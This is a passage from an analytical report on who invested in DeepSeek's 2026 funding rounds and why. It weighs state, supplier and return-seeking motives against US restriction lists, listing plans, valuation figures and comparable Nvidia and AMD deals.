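Direct ownership also gives the fund access to information. Chinese company law lets any shareholder in a limited company read shareholder meeting minutes, board resolutions and financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. Chengyan's partners don't have these rights at DeepSeek because they own shares in the partnership, not in DeepSeek. The state may therefore see more of DeepSeek's finances than Tencent does, although Tencent invested ten times as much.

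Small state holdings in China can also matter because some, called golden shares, give the state more influence than their size implies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The AI fund could have negotiated something similar with DeepSeek, but no press account of either round mentions the fund getting a board seat or a veto.

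### Investors on American restriction lists

Several of the companies behind the round were already on American restriction lists. The 1260H list, named after a section of a 2020 defence law, covers companies the Pentagon regards as working with China's military. Since June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with them. Americans may not trade shares in companies on the Treasury's list, and exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a list of telecom equipment and services it considers a security risk.

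| Company | List | Date added |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Pentagon 1260H list | January 2025 |
| CATL | Pentagon 1260H list | January 2025 |
| China Mobile | Pentagon 1260H list and Treasury list | June 2021 |
| | FCC list (its American subsidiary) | March 2022 |
| China Telecom | Pentagon 1260H list and Treasury list | June 2021 |
| | FCC list (its American subsidiary) | March 2022 |
| SMIC (linked through Juyuan) | Commerce Entity List | December 2020 |
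| | Pentagon 1260H list and Treasury list | June 2021 |
| CXMT (linked through its chairman) | Pentagon 1260H list | January 2025 |

IDG Capital was also on the Pentagon's list from January 2024, until the Pentagon removed it that December.

Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom supplied about 31 billion yuan, or 29% of the round. Nearly two thirds of this came from Tencent and CATL, which are private companies. A company on a US list has its own reason to want Chinese suppliers and partners, because it has seen how quickly access to American ones can change. It also has less to lose by investing in a company that the US government distrusts. American policy could therefore lead these investors to back DeepSeek without any instruction from Beijing.

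Luxshare, by contrast, depends on Apple for much of its business and has good reason to stay out of disputes with Washington, yet it invested 2.9 billion yuan. The risk has grown since then. On 20 October, after most investors had committed their money, 每经网 reported in a headline that the United States had banned government use of DeepSeek.

Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and has required them to report investments in developers of many smaller models. Training compute is commonly estimated as six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A successor that needed just over three times as much compute would exceed the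 threshold. American funds would therefore have faced a serious legal risk by investing, and their absence left more of the round to Chinese investors, including state ones.

### China Mobile and China Telecom as customers and suppliers

The two telecom operators put in 11 billion yuan, about two fifths of the state money, and both have commercial reasons to be interested in DeepSeek. Their phone businesses are growing slowly, while their cloud businesses have grown much faster. According to their annual reports for 2024, China Mobile's cloud revenue rose 20.4% to 100.4 billion yuan and China Telecom's rose 17.1% to 113.9 billion. Each company's total revenue grew by about 3% that year.

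Both operators made DeepSeek's models available to business customers on their clouds in February 2025. They also sell AI usage packages, much as they sell mobile data. The models are open-weight, so the operators pay nothing for them and earn their money by renting out computing power. Each better model DeepSeek releases gives customers a reason to rent more computing power.

This gives China Mobile an interest in DeepSeek's success, but China Mobile doesn't need shares to benefit. Alibaba's cloud can offer the same models without having paid 8 billion yuan. The operators have a stronger reason to invest if DeepSeek might become their customer. A company that wants to expand quickly needs buildings, electricity and fast connections between sites, all of which the operators can supply. China Mobile opened a large AI computing centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2024, and China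 Telecom has a big data-centre park in the same city.

The figures look more plausible for China Mobile than for CATL. For the stake to be worth 10% more to China Mobile than to a fund, it would have to bring in about 800 million yuan of extra profit. At a 10% profit margin on new cloud revenue, that would take 8 billion yuan of additional sales in total. China Mobile's cloud business grew by about twice that in 2024 alone. One large hosting contract with DeepSeek could bring in that much over several years, although neither operator has announced one.

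The investment was also easy to afford. It came to about 6% of China Mobile's 2024 profit and 9% of China Telecom's.

Both groups may also have had a political reason to invest. The central government owns them and appoints their leaders, who are expected to support national technology policy as well as earn profits. But China Unicom, the third large state operator, is not among Chengyan's partners, even though it also runs a cloud that offers DeepSeek's models. If Beijing had told the operators to invest, it would be odd to leave one out. China Unicom could have invested through another investor's fund, but the other two had no need to.

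### Signs for and against central direction

About 26 of the 27 billion yuan of state money went into Chengyan, where Liang controls the votes. A government that wanted to steer DeepSeek through its shareholding would be unlikely to put 96% of its money where it had no say. It can also influence the company by regulating AI services and deciding which chips state-funded data centres may use. But it doesn't need shares to do either, so these powers cannot explain why state companies bought shares.

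Two state investors are missing from the list, which also counts against a central plan. The first, described in 杨's account, had rules that barred it from investing through a holding structure. The state AI fund had been allowed to invest directly, so an exception was possible, but nobody made one for this investor. The second is the Hefei state platform, which was in talks in August. Even if it put its money into another fund, the result looks more like separate negotiations than an allocation decided by Beijing.

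The state did not lead the round either. Tencent and CATL were the largest outside investors in both of DeepSeek's rounds. According to 智东西, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money raised over the two rounds and state investors about 19%. This differs from the common pattern described by Fortune (2026), in which state-backed capital anchors a large Chinese funding round and private investors join it. Fortune's examples include the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun.

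DeepSeek's own selection rules may account for some of the state money, because state investors could meet them more easily. DeepSeek needed another 50 billion yuan within a few months, and it checked the people and companies behind every investor. Large state institutions can each invest several billion yuan, and their owners are easy to identify. A private fund that had to raise the same amount from dozens of backers risked having one of them rejected.

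### A supply chain that does not need shares

Huawei, the most important Chinese supplier of AI processors, is not on the list of investors. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) links to its September report that DeepSeek was planning a cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Huawei rates each chip at 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the eight-bit arithmetic common in AI. Nvidia's B300 chip can do about 4.5 times as many.

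On paper, the Huawei cluster would therefore match about 4,400 of those servers, which would cost about 84 billion yuan at October's price in China. The comparison is rough, because real performance also depends on the software and on how well the chips communicate. But the cluster would be comparable in scale to anything DeepSeek could buy from Nvidia with the money from the round. It would also do more to connect a Chinese model to Chinese chips than any shareholding in Chengyan, and DeepSeek planned it without Huawei being a known shareholder.

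Other parts of the supply chain have formed in the same way. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) links to a report from early August, more than two months before the round closed, that DeepSeek's V4 Flash had become available on the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed platform that connects computing centres. In October, 每经网 reported that a Hefei data-centre company and the chip designer Hygon had reached a cooperation agreement to build a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips in Hunan.

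The argument is weakest on power. China's large electricity generators and grid companies are state-owned, but none of them is a partner in Chengyan. The energy connection comes from CATL, a private company.

DeepSeek's need for Nvidia chips also fits poorly with this view. The Information's sources gave two reasons for doubling the round, and one was the rising price of Nvidia servers, so DeepSeek evidently still plans to buy them. It could be doing so only until Chinese chips are good enough, in which case the Huawei cluster and the Nvidia purchases are part of the same plan. State money would then be helping DeepSeek through the transition, as would money from the other investors.

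杨 reports that a large share of the investors cited support for Chinese models as one reason for taking part, though the article does not say how many of them were state investors or how much weight they gave it. Private companies, particularly those that have been on an American list, can sincerely want to support Chinese models. But an investor who cared only about the return would lose nothing by mentioning the national interest, and might please both DeepSeek and the government.

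## The view that investors are betting on a listing and on their own share prices

Financial investors supplied about 49 billion yuan of the second round, and they have no batteries, phones or networks to sell. The simplest explanation is that they expect DeepSeek's shares to be worth more once the company lists on a stock exchange. Industrial investors can hope for the same gain. Those that are publicly listed might also profit sooner if their own share prices rise because DeepSeek chose them.

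### The planned listing

Reports of a listing began in mid-July, a month after the first round closed. DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks and wanted its accounts finished by the end of December, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. It would then apply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and list in 2027.

On 9 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) added that CITIC had started due diligence but had not yet signed a formal agreement with DeepSeek. Later that month Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, became DeepSeek's first chief financial officer. 刘晓洁 still gave much the same timetable on 19 November, with an application at the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027.

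That timetable looks tight. Before a Chinese company can apply to list, its bank has to spend at least three months training the company's managers in the rules and checking its controls, and the company has to register this with the local regulator. 21世纪经济报道's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备* (2026) found no registration in Zhejiang by 10 September and calculated that DeepSeek needed to register that month to apply by the end of the year. If it waited until the round closed in late October, it cannot apply before late January. A short delay would matter little to the second-round investors, who probably cannot sell before autumn 2029 anyway.

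Listing rules have become more favourable to DeepSeek. On 17 June, the day after the first round closed, the head of China's securities regulator announced that AI companies could use the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, which requires neither profit nor revenue. DeepSeek may not need that standard, because another admits loss-making companies with at least 300 million yuan of revenue in their latest financial year, and DeepSeek reportedly passed that figure by July. An investment banker told 21世纪经济报道 that DeepSeek might want a full year of accounts to support its valuation, which would also explain the wait until December.

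### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing and also paid about 8 billion yuan for a 1.32% stake in the company. A bank that prepares a listing is supposed to check the company on behalf of the people who will buy its shares. But CITIC will earn a fee only if the listing goes ahead, and its stake will be worth more if the share price is high.

CITIC's stake in DeepSeek is probably a larger interest than the fee it could earn from the listing. If DeepSeek raised 60 billion yuan in the listing and CITIC charged 1%, the fee would be 600 million yuan. A 10% change in DeepSeek's value would change the value of CITIC's stake by 800 million yuan.

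Owning shares can also make a bank more careful, because it loses money if the price collapses. For this reason, the STAR Market requires the bank sponsoring a listing to buy between 2% and 5% of the shares on offer, up to a limit of 1 billion yuan, and to hold them for two years. CITIC's stake in DeepSeek is eight times the 1 billion yuan limit.

CITIC may also have invested partly to win work on DeepSeek's listing. It is already preparing listings of AI chip, robot and self-driving companies, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), and DeepSeek would be the most prominent client among them. Commentators think CATL also invested partly to win business from DeepSeek. In CITIC's case, though, several news organisations have reported that DeepSeek hired the investor.

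### What a buyer could gain

An investor who put in 1 billion yuan when DeepSeek was worth 605.5 billion yuan owns 0.165% of the company. The table shows what that stake would be worth at three market values, before tax, fees and dilution. The yearly returns are for an investor who sells after three years at the value shown. The last column does the same for 1 billion yuan invested in June, when each share cost about 30% less.

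| Value of DeepSeek (billion yuan) | October investment becomes (billion yuan) | Yearly return on October investment | June investment becomes (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.66 | −13% | 0.94 |
| 600 | 0.99 | −0.3% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | +18% | 2.35 |

A listing would normally also add new shares, which would reduce existing shareholders' percentages. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, DeepSeek would have to be worth about 673 billion yuan for October's investors to break even. Ignoring dilution, an investor who wanted a return of 10% a year for three years would need DeepSeek to be worth about 806 billion yuan.

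The June investors have a much better chance of a profit than the October investors. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that Korrun, a listed luggage maker with an indirect stake, disclosed a first-round valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. If DeepSeek's valuation fell to 400 billion yuan, the June investors would lose about 6% and the October investors a third. The hope of an easy gain before a listing therefore explains the first round better than the second.

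Still, most of June's investors invested again. Those who had bought through Liang's partnership had a right to financial information and priority in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). They should have known more about DeepSeek than the newcomers did, but they still paid the higher price. Some may only have wanted to keep their percentage stake from shrinking, but Monolith and CATL bought far more than they needed for that.

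### The price compared with DeepSeek's revenue

DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025. It lost 715 million over the same months, compared with 935 million in 2025. These figures come from people who spoke to The Information, as summarised in 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). At that pace DeepSeek would take in about 814 million yuan in a year, and its second-round valuation would be more than 700 times that amount.

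Revenue was growing so fast that the average is misleading. Annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The price is about 180 times annualised revenue using the August figure and about 90 times using the September figure.

The July figure is hard to reconcile with the seven-month total unless revenue grew very steeply. Annualised revenue of $450 million is about 250 million yuan a month, so July alone would account for more than half of DeepSeek's revenue from January to July. That is possible, because DeepSeek released V4 in April and demand grew quickly. The annualised figure may also include sales that DeepSeek had not yet recorded in its accounts.

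Part of September's jump came from higher prices. On 17 August DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of text written by its V4 Flash model from 2 yuan to 9 yuan per million tokens, with a 50% discount at quieter times. The increase may not last if customers move to other open-weight models.

The timing favoured the second-round investors. If Sacra's figures are right, DeepSeek's annualised revenue doubled from August to September while the price of its shares stayed the same.

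DeepSeek would still have to grow a great deal to be worth what they paid. If the stock market valued it at 20 times its yearly revenue in 2029, which would still be a high price for most companies, it would need about $4.5 billion of revenue for October's investors to get their money back. That is 4.5 times the September figure. At the same multiple, a value of 1,000 billion yuan would require about $7.5 billion of revenue.

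Profit is further off. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure from January to July, 23 times its revenue. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) rightly warns against treating the difference as a loss. Companies spread the cost of servers they buy over the years they expect to use them, so much of the spending has yet to appear in the accounts. If DeepSeek spent the whole 105.5 billion on equipment and spread the cost over five years, it would have to charge 21 billion a year against its profits, more than three times September's annualised revenue.

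The gross margins are more encouraging. DeepSeek kept 44.6% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its services, and 82.9% on sales through its API. The overall margin is probably lower because the free chatbot uses computing power and brings in little money. If most future growth comes from the API, revenue could cover the cost of new servers sooner than it would at the overall margin.

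### Why funds accepted the price

Some investors told Caijing that they looked at how good DeepSeek's future models might be and at its chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), because they could not price such a company on its current cash flow. A fund that gave DeepSeek a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10 trillion yuan would value it at 1 trillion, even if the fund expected to lose its whole investment otherwise.

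This reasoning suits venture capital, which usually earns most of its profit from a few very successful companies. It also makes the lack of votes less important, since a fund mainly needs to be able to sell its shares one day. But nobody can check the one-in-ten estimate. If the chance is one in twenty, the same calculation gives 500 billion, and the fund has overpaid.

Investors had also just seen Zhipu's shares rise more than 2,400% after it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January, from an offer price of HK$116.2 to HK$2,980. At its peak the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion. By comparison, a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan for the better-known DeepSeek could look cheap.

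Fund managers also have reasons to invest that do not depend on the return. They charge their backers a yearly fee, and a manager charging 1% on a fund the size of Monolith's would earn 75 million yuan a year whether or not DeepSeek did well. Having invested in DeepSeek should also make it easier to raise the next fund. The backers need to be much more confident about the listing than the managers do, because they pay the fees and bear nearly all of the losses.

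### CATL's results and its share price

CATL is the main example of an investor that might gain through its own shares. Its revenue reached a record 165.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, but profit grew only 14.5%, after 48.5% in the first quarter and 36.5% in the second. Its mainland shares fell 12.03% on the first trading day after the results, to about half their 7 May high. 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) had already reported in early September that CATL was investing in DeepSeek again. On 22 October, within days of the results, the press named CATL as one of the main investors in a round of about 100 billion yuan.

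字母榜, in its column on 虎嗅, argued that DeepSeek was doing CATL the favour by letting it invest. Many investors with money had failed to get into the round, so being chosen was an endorsement, and it gave CATL a story about growth in AI to tell its worried shareholders. The column adds that a new story can sometimes restore confidence better than a share buyback.

The possible reward is large compared with the cost. CATL and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, together put 10 billion yuan into the round. A 1% rise in share price adds the same amount to the value of a company worth 1 trillion yuan, a level CATL first passed in 2021. Zeng, CATL's largest shareholder, would benefit personally from a rise.

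But the fall in CATL's shares cannot have prompted the investment. CATL joined the first round in late May, when its latest results showed profit up by almost half. Commitments to the second round had reached about 100 billion yuan by mid-October, before CATL published its third-quarter figures. Its managers probably knew by then that profit growth was slowing, and the shares had been falling since May, so they may have welcomed some good news. But they did little to publicize the investment, and the record of the October call does not mention DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have insisted on silence after the summer's leak.

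The column cites Lenovo as a precedent. Lenovo's market value rose from about HK$110 billion at the start of the year to more than HK$460 billion on 18 September, as investors who had long treated it as just a computer assembler began to see it as an AI company. But Lenovo's AI-related revenue had grown 60% in a year and made up 35% of its sales. Its shareholders were paying for orders, and CATL gets no orders from its 2.8% stake in DeepSeek. The column itself says that CATL has yet to prove it can make good profits from AI.

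### Other listed investors

Tencent, Meituan, NetEase, Ctrip, Midea, Luxshare, GigaDevice and the two telecom operators are also listed. Xiaohongshu and vivo are not, so they cannot have invested their 4 billion yuan to raise a share price, although Xiaohongshu might want a well-known holding if it lists one day.

The argument fits some of the smaller companies behind the funds better. Monolith's backers include a drinks chain and a mining company, which have little to sell to DeepSeek and no special need for its models. They must have wanted the return, the publicity or both. Korrun, a luggage maker, is a similar case from the first round. A link to DeepSeek can raise its share price more than China Mobile's, because few people would buy China Mobile shares for a small holding in an AI company.

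Share prices could help to test this view, but only with a suitable comparison. The Information named most of the investors on 30 October, so most of the names in the records of 19 November were already public. AI shares were also falling in these weeks, so a company's shares could drop even if investors liked the DeepSeek stake. Comparing the telecom operators would be a fairer test. If China Mobile and China Telecom rose on 30 October and China Unicom, which is not among the registered investors, did not, the stake would be a likely reason. Press coverage of the round has included no such comparison.

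Even a clear rise in an investor's share price would show only that shareholders welcomed the news, not why managers had invested months earlier. Shareholders might also have expected new business from DeepSeek, as the supplier argument predicts. A large rise would be hard to justify by the value of the DeepSeek shares alone. If DeepSeek's valuation reached 1,000 billion yuan, China Mobile would gain 5.2 billion, less than 4% of its 2024 profit.

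### What happened to Zhipu and MiniMax

The rise in Zhipu's share price was one reason to expect a gain from DeepSeek's listing, but Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares later fell a long way. 智东西, summarising The Information's October report, attributes the fall partly to early investors becoming free to sell. Just after a listing, only a small part of a company's shares can be traded, so a few eager buyers can push the price very high. Once early investors can sell, the supply grows and the price may drop sharply.

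DeepSeek would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it lists by issuing new shares equal to 10% of the company, the outside investors from both rounds will own about 22%. Under the three-year rule, the June investors could sell from June 2029 and the others from about October. Within a few months, they could sell more than twice as many shares as DeepSeek sold in the listing. An investor whose 1 billion yuan stake is worth 1.65 billion on the first day of trading could therefore still lose money by the time it can sell.

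Taxes and fees also reduce the gain, which put off some would-be investors. Funds commonly charge 2% a year and a fifth of the profit. In the best of the three cases in the table, DeepSeek reaches 1,000 billion yuan after three years. A company that invested through such a fund would then earn a modest return of about 10% a year after these fees and corporate tax at 25%, compared with 18% before them. Companies with a direct place in Chengyan avoid most of the fees, which may be one reason such places were so popular.

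The autumn fall in AI shares has made a valuation of 1,000 billion less likely, though most investors had committed their money before the worst of it. DeepSeek was worried enough about a bubble to raise a cash reserve. Its investors could see the same danger, and they were buying shares they would be unable to sell if a bubble burst.

A company that only wanted to profit from AI could have bought listed shares. MiniMax publishes its accounts, and TechNode's summary of them shows about $116 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, more than DeepSeek earned in seven months. MiniMax's shareholders can also sell on any trading day. Midea or Luxshare could have bought shares in MiniMax or Zhipu after their prices fell, without giving up voting rights or waiting until 2029 to sell.

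However, anyone can buy listed shares, so buying them would not have shown that these companies had been chosen as investors. Listed shares also don't come at a discount, whereas DeepSeek could probably have charged more for its shares, given how many investors wanted them. Anyone who received an allocation in September had good reason to think it was worth more than it cost, though that may no longer be true after the fall in AI shares.

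## Where the four views disagree, and the evidence on each point

Investors would have signed the same papers in October whether they wanted orders, a reliable model, a stronger Chinese supply chain or a profit on their shares. But they would expect different things to happen afterwards depending on their motive, and some of those expectations can already be compared with evidence.

### Does a stake bring business?

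If the supplier view is right, CATL and the chip investors should sell more to DeepSeek than they would have without investing. The platform view predicts that vivo or Meituan will get better service from DeepSeek than a rival that holds no shares. The state view predicts that DeepSeek will trade with Chinese suppliers whether or not they are shareholders. An investor who only wants a return doesn't need to trade with DeepSeek.

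The best-documented comparison is with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD have both made deals with OpenAI that combine chip sales with shares. Nvidia bought shares in its customer, as CATL did, whereas AMD offered its own shares to OpenAI.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. The letter was not binding, and a few weeks later Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Says There’s No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed* that it might never lead to a final agreement. By early 2026 the planned investment had shrunk to a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI still became an early customer for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

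Nvidia then offered its credit to help finance a huge data centre for OpenAI in Ohio, because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating and lenders were wary. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of the cost, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that by mid-August the planned guarantee was less than half as large. *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Bloomberg, 2026) put OpenAI's total capacity at the site at up to about 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028.

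Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 July gives the final terms. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia therefore won this exclusive business through a guarantee that OpenAI badly needed, not through its shareholding. The shares did not keep AMD out either, because OpenAI had also agreed to buy AMD's chips.

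AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers up to 6 gigawatts of processors. It also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) explains that OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys chips and AMD's share price reaches set levels. At the early November price of about $484, all 160 million shares would be worth $77 billion.

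OpenAI had earned none of these shares by 26 September. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had planned to start deploying the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. Shipments of the new chips began, and in the third quarter AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion for OpenAI's warrant and a similar one held by Meta. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years.

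The incentive was large, but it is hard to tell how many of the sales depended on it. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites the analyst Bob O'Donnell, who thought the warrants had helped with some sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

AMD's deal with Anthropic is closer to what CATL did, because the supplier is buying shares in its customer. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion alongside a 2-gigawatt supply agreement. Anthropic was already using AMD's earlier chips, so their relationship predates the investment.

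In each of these deals, the companies announced the computing capacity involved. CATL and DeepSeek have announced nothing similar, and CATL's money, unlike Nvidia's guarantee, was easy to replace.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, warned that a fall in AI spending would reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its investments. The same risk weakens the idea that Zhu Yiming's stake is insurance.

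Research on older industries gives some support to the idea that a stake brings business. *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships* (Fee, Hadlock and Thomas, 2006) studied more than 10,000 relationships between American suppliers and their customers, and found that those in which the customer owned shares in the supplier lasted significantly longer. But companies may buy shares in suppliers they already expect to keep, so the shares may not be why the relationships lasted. The finding is also more relevant to Tencent, which uses DeepSeek's models, than to CATL, which wants to sell to DeepSeek.

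In *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, Allen and Phillips (2000) studied American companies in which another company had bought a large block of shares. Investment and profitability rose most at those that also had an alliance, joint venture or other business tie with the buyer. Both studies cover listed companies, not start-ups. If the pattern holds for DeepSeek's investors, CATL's stake in VNET, which came with a cooperation agreement, is more likely to lead to battery orders than its stake in DeepSeek.

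Comparing how DeepSeek treats shareholders and similar companies outside the round would be the best test of whether the stakes bring better treatment. China Mobile and China Unicom could both host DeepSeek's servers, and vivo has several rivals that would like early access to a new model. If DeepSeek treated both groups alike before late 2026 and consistently favoured the shareholders from then on, the stakes would probably be the reason.

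### Where DeepSeek spends its money

If the supplier or state view is right, much of the 105.5 billion yuan will go to Chinese chips. Tencent and Meituan, as users of the models, would prefer whatever hardware makes DeepSeek better and more reliable, and so would an investor waiting for the listing.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and evidently still plans to buy Nvidia's B300 servers. Such purchases benefit the Chinese chip investors very little, because TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, and South Korean and American companies make the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. CXMT could at most supply the ordinary DRAM elsewhere in the server.

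Much of the money would not reach any chip maker. A B300 server costs 19 million yuan in China, and more than 15 million of that is a scarcity premium, most of which presumably goes to the dealers who can obtain the servers.

The planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips would help Chinese chip companies much more. Analysts generally believe that SMIC manufactures Huawei's AI processors, so an order of this size would give it a lot of work. The cluster would also need about 23 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, based on Huawei's 2025 announcement that each 950DT would have 144 gigabytes of Huawei's own design. The 4,400 Nvidia servers with the same computing power on paper would have about 10 million gigabytes.

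CXMT benefits only if it makes the memory chips in Huawei's design, and Huawei did not name the manufacturer when it announced the chips. Accounts of DeepSeek's purchases also focus on processors, so there is little direct evidence of how much Chinese memory it uses.

CATL would also gain from the choice of Huawei. An earlier Huawei system with 384 chips reportedly draws about 560 kilowatts, or nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the new cluster would need about 230 megawatts before cooling, nearly three times the 83 megawatts estimated for a site filled with Nvidia servers. CATL's profit from supplying four hours of battery storage would rise from about 33 million yuan to about 90 million yuan, still less than 1% of what it and its chairman invested in October.

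DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a cool climate and strong winds. The Huawei cluster is due to be built in the same region, so the two may be one project. CATL would benefit most if DeepSeek had its own site and drew power directly from wind farms. China Mobile and China Telecom would benefit less, because they could sell DeepSeek network connections but would lose the chance to rent it space in their own centres in nearby Hohhot.

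The Huawei plan fits the supplier and state views, while the Nvidia purchases fit the idea that an investor mainly wants the best models soon. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure from January to July. A breakdown of that sum, and of its spending since October, would show which kind of hardware it relies on more.

### Who is missing

Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and JD.com are not among Chengyan's registered partners. Any of them could have put money into a fund that is a registered partner, but DeepSeek would almost certainly have known.

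杨 does not name the companies that DeepSeek rejected or those that chose not to invest, so any reason given for these four companies' absence is an inference.

JD.com probably chose not to invest again. It had priority in October as a first-round investor, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have turned it away. The shares had become more expensive, and JD.com had other costly plans. In the second and third quarters of 2025 it lost about 30 billion yuan on new businesses, mainly food delivery, where it competes with Meituan.

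If JD.com invested for access to DeepSeek, a second purchase would add little, because it is still a shareholder and already has whatever access a shareholder gets. The same reasoning makes CATL's second purchase harder to explain as a bid for orders. CATL's June shares already made it one of the largest outside owners, yet it doubled its investment at the higher price. It may have wanted to look more committed than other suppliers, but an expected profit on the shares is a simpler explanation for the larger purchase.

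The platform view correctly predicts that Alibaba and ByteDance would stay out, because both have strong models of their own. But a company that wanted only a return would have been interested in DeepSeek even if it had its own model. Alibaba has invested in competing AI developers before, and in 2024 it reported owning about 36% of Moonshot. It may have thought it already owned enough of the industry, or DeepSeek may not have wanted a direct competitor among its owners. DeepSeek may have objected to ByteDance for the same reason. Evidence that either company tried to invest and was refused would support the return view, because neither needed DeepSeek's models.

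Huawei's absence is the hardest to explain with the supplier view, because the Inner Mongolia cluster would make Huawei a far larger supplier to DeepSeek than any registered partner is likely to become. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, mostly buys into companies that supply Huawei with chips, materials and tools, much as CXMT's funds do. Huawei may therefore have had little interest in owning part of a customer. DeepSeek also had some reason to keep Huawei out, because a model developer that buys from several chip companies may not want the largest of them as a shareholder.

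But MetaX, one of Huawei's smaller competitors, did invest through Monolith's fund. If DeepSeek began buying MetaX processors in large numbers, that would greatly strengthen the case that a stake brings orders. If it kept buying mainly from Huawei and Nvidia, that would suggest that performance and supply matter more to it than who owns its shares.

### How much each stake matters to its investor

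An investor that needed the return or depended on DeepSeek might be expected to invest a large sum relative to its size. The table compares four second-round investments with the investors' profits. It also shows each investor's gain, before tax and dilution, if DeepSeek's value rose to 1,000 billion yuan.

| Investor | Estimated investment (billion yuan) | Profit used for comparison | Investment in days of profit | Gain in days of profit |
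|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATL | 10.0 | About 240 million yuan a day in 2026 | 42 | 27 |
| China Mobile | 8.0 | 138.4 billion yuan in 2024 | 21 | 14 |
| GigaDevice | 1.5 | 11.07 billion yuan in January–September 2026 | 37 | 24 |
| Geely | 1.0 | 16.6 billion yuan in 2024 | 22 | 14 |

The figure for CATL's daily profit comes from 刘诗雨, and the one for GigaDevice's nine-month profit comes from 21世纪商业评论. The CATL figure counts the whole 10 billion as the company's money, although CATL's chairman supplied part of it. The Geely profit is for the listed carmaker, Geely Automobile, but the partner in Chengyan appears to belong to its parent group.

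Each of the four companies could recover a total loss of its October investment with three to six weeks of profit. This helps explain why they accepted DeepSeek's terms. Because the possible loss was so small relative to profit, their managers may not have needed a precise forecast of either the listing or future orders.

The possible gains from a successful listing are modest as well, but larger than the likely profit from selling to DeepSeek. CATL would make about 6.5 billion yuan if DeepSeek's value reached 1,000 billion yuan. To earn that from batteries, at a profit of 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it would have to sell nearly 80 extra gigawatt-hours, about 200 times what a site filled with Nvidia servers would need. China Mobile would gain 5.2 billion yuan. To earn that from cloud services at a 10% margin, it would need 52 billion yuan of extra sales, about half its 2024 cloud revenue.

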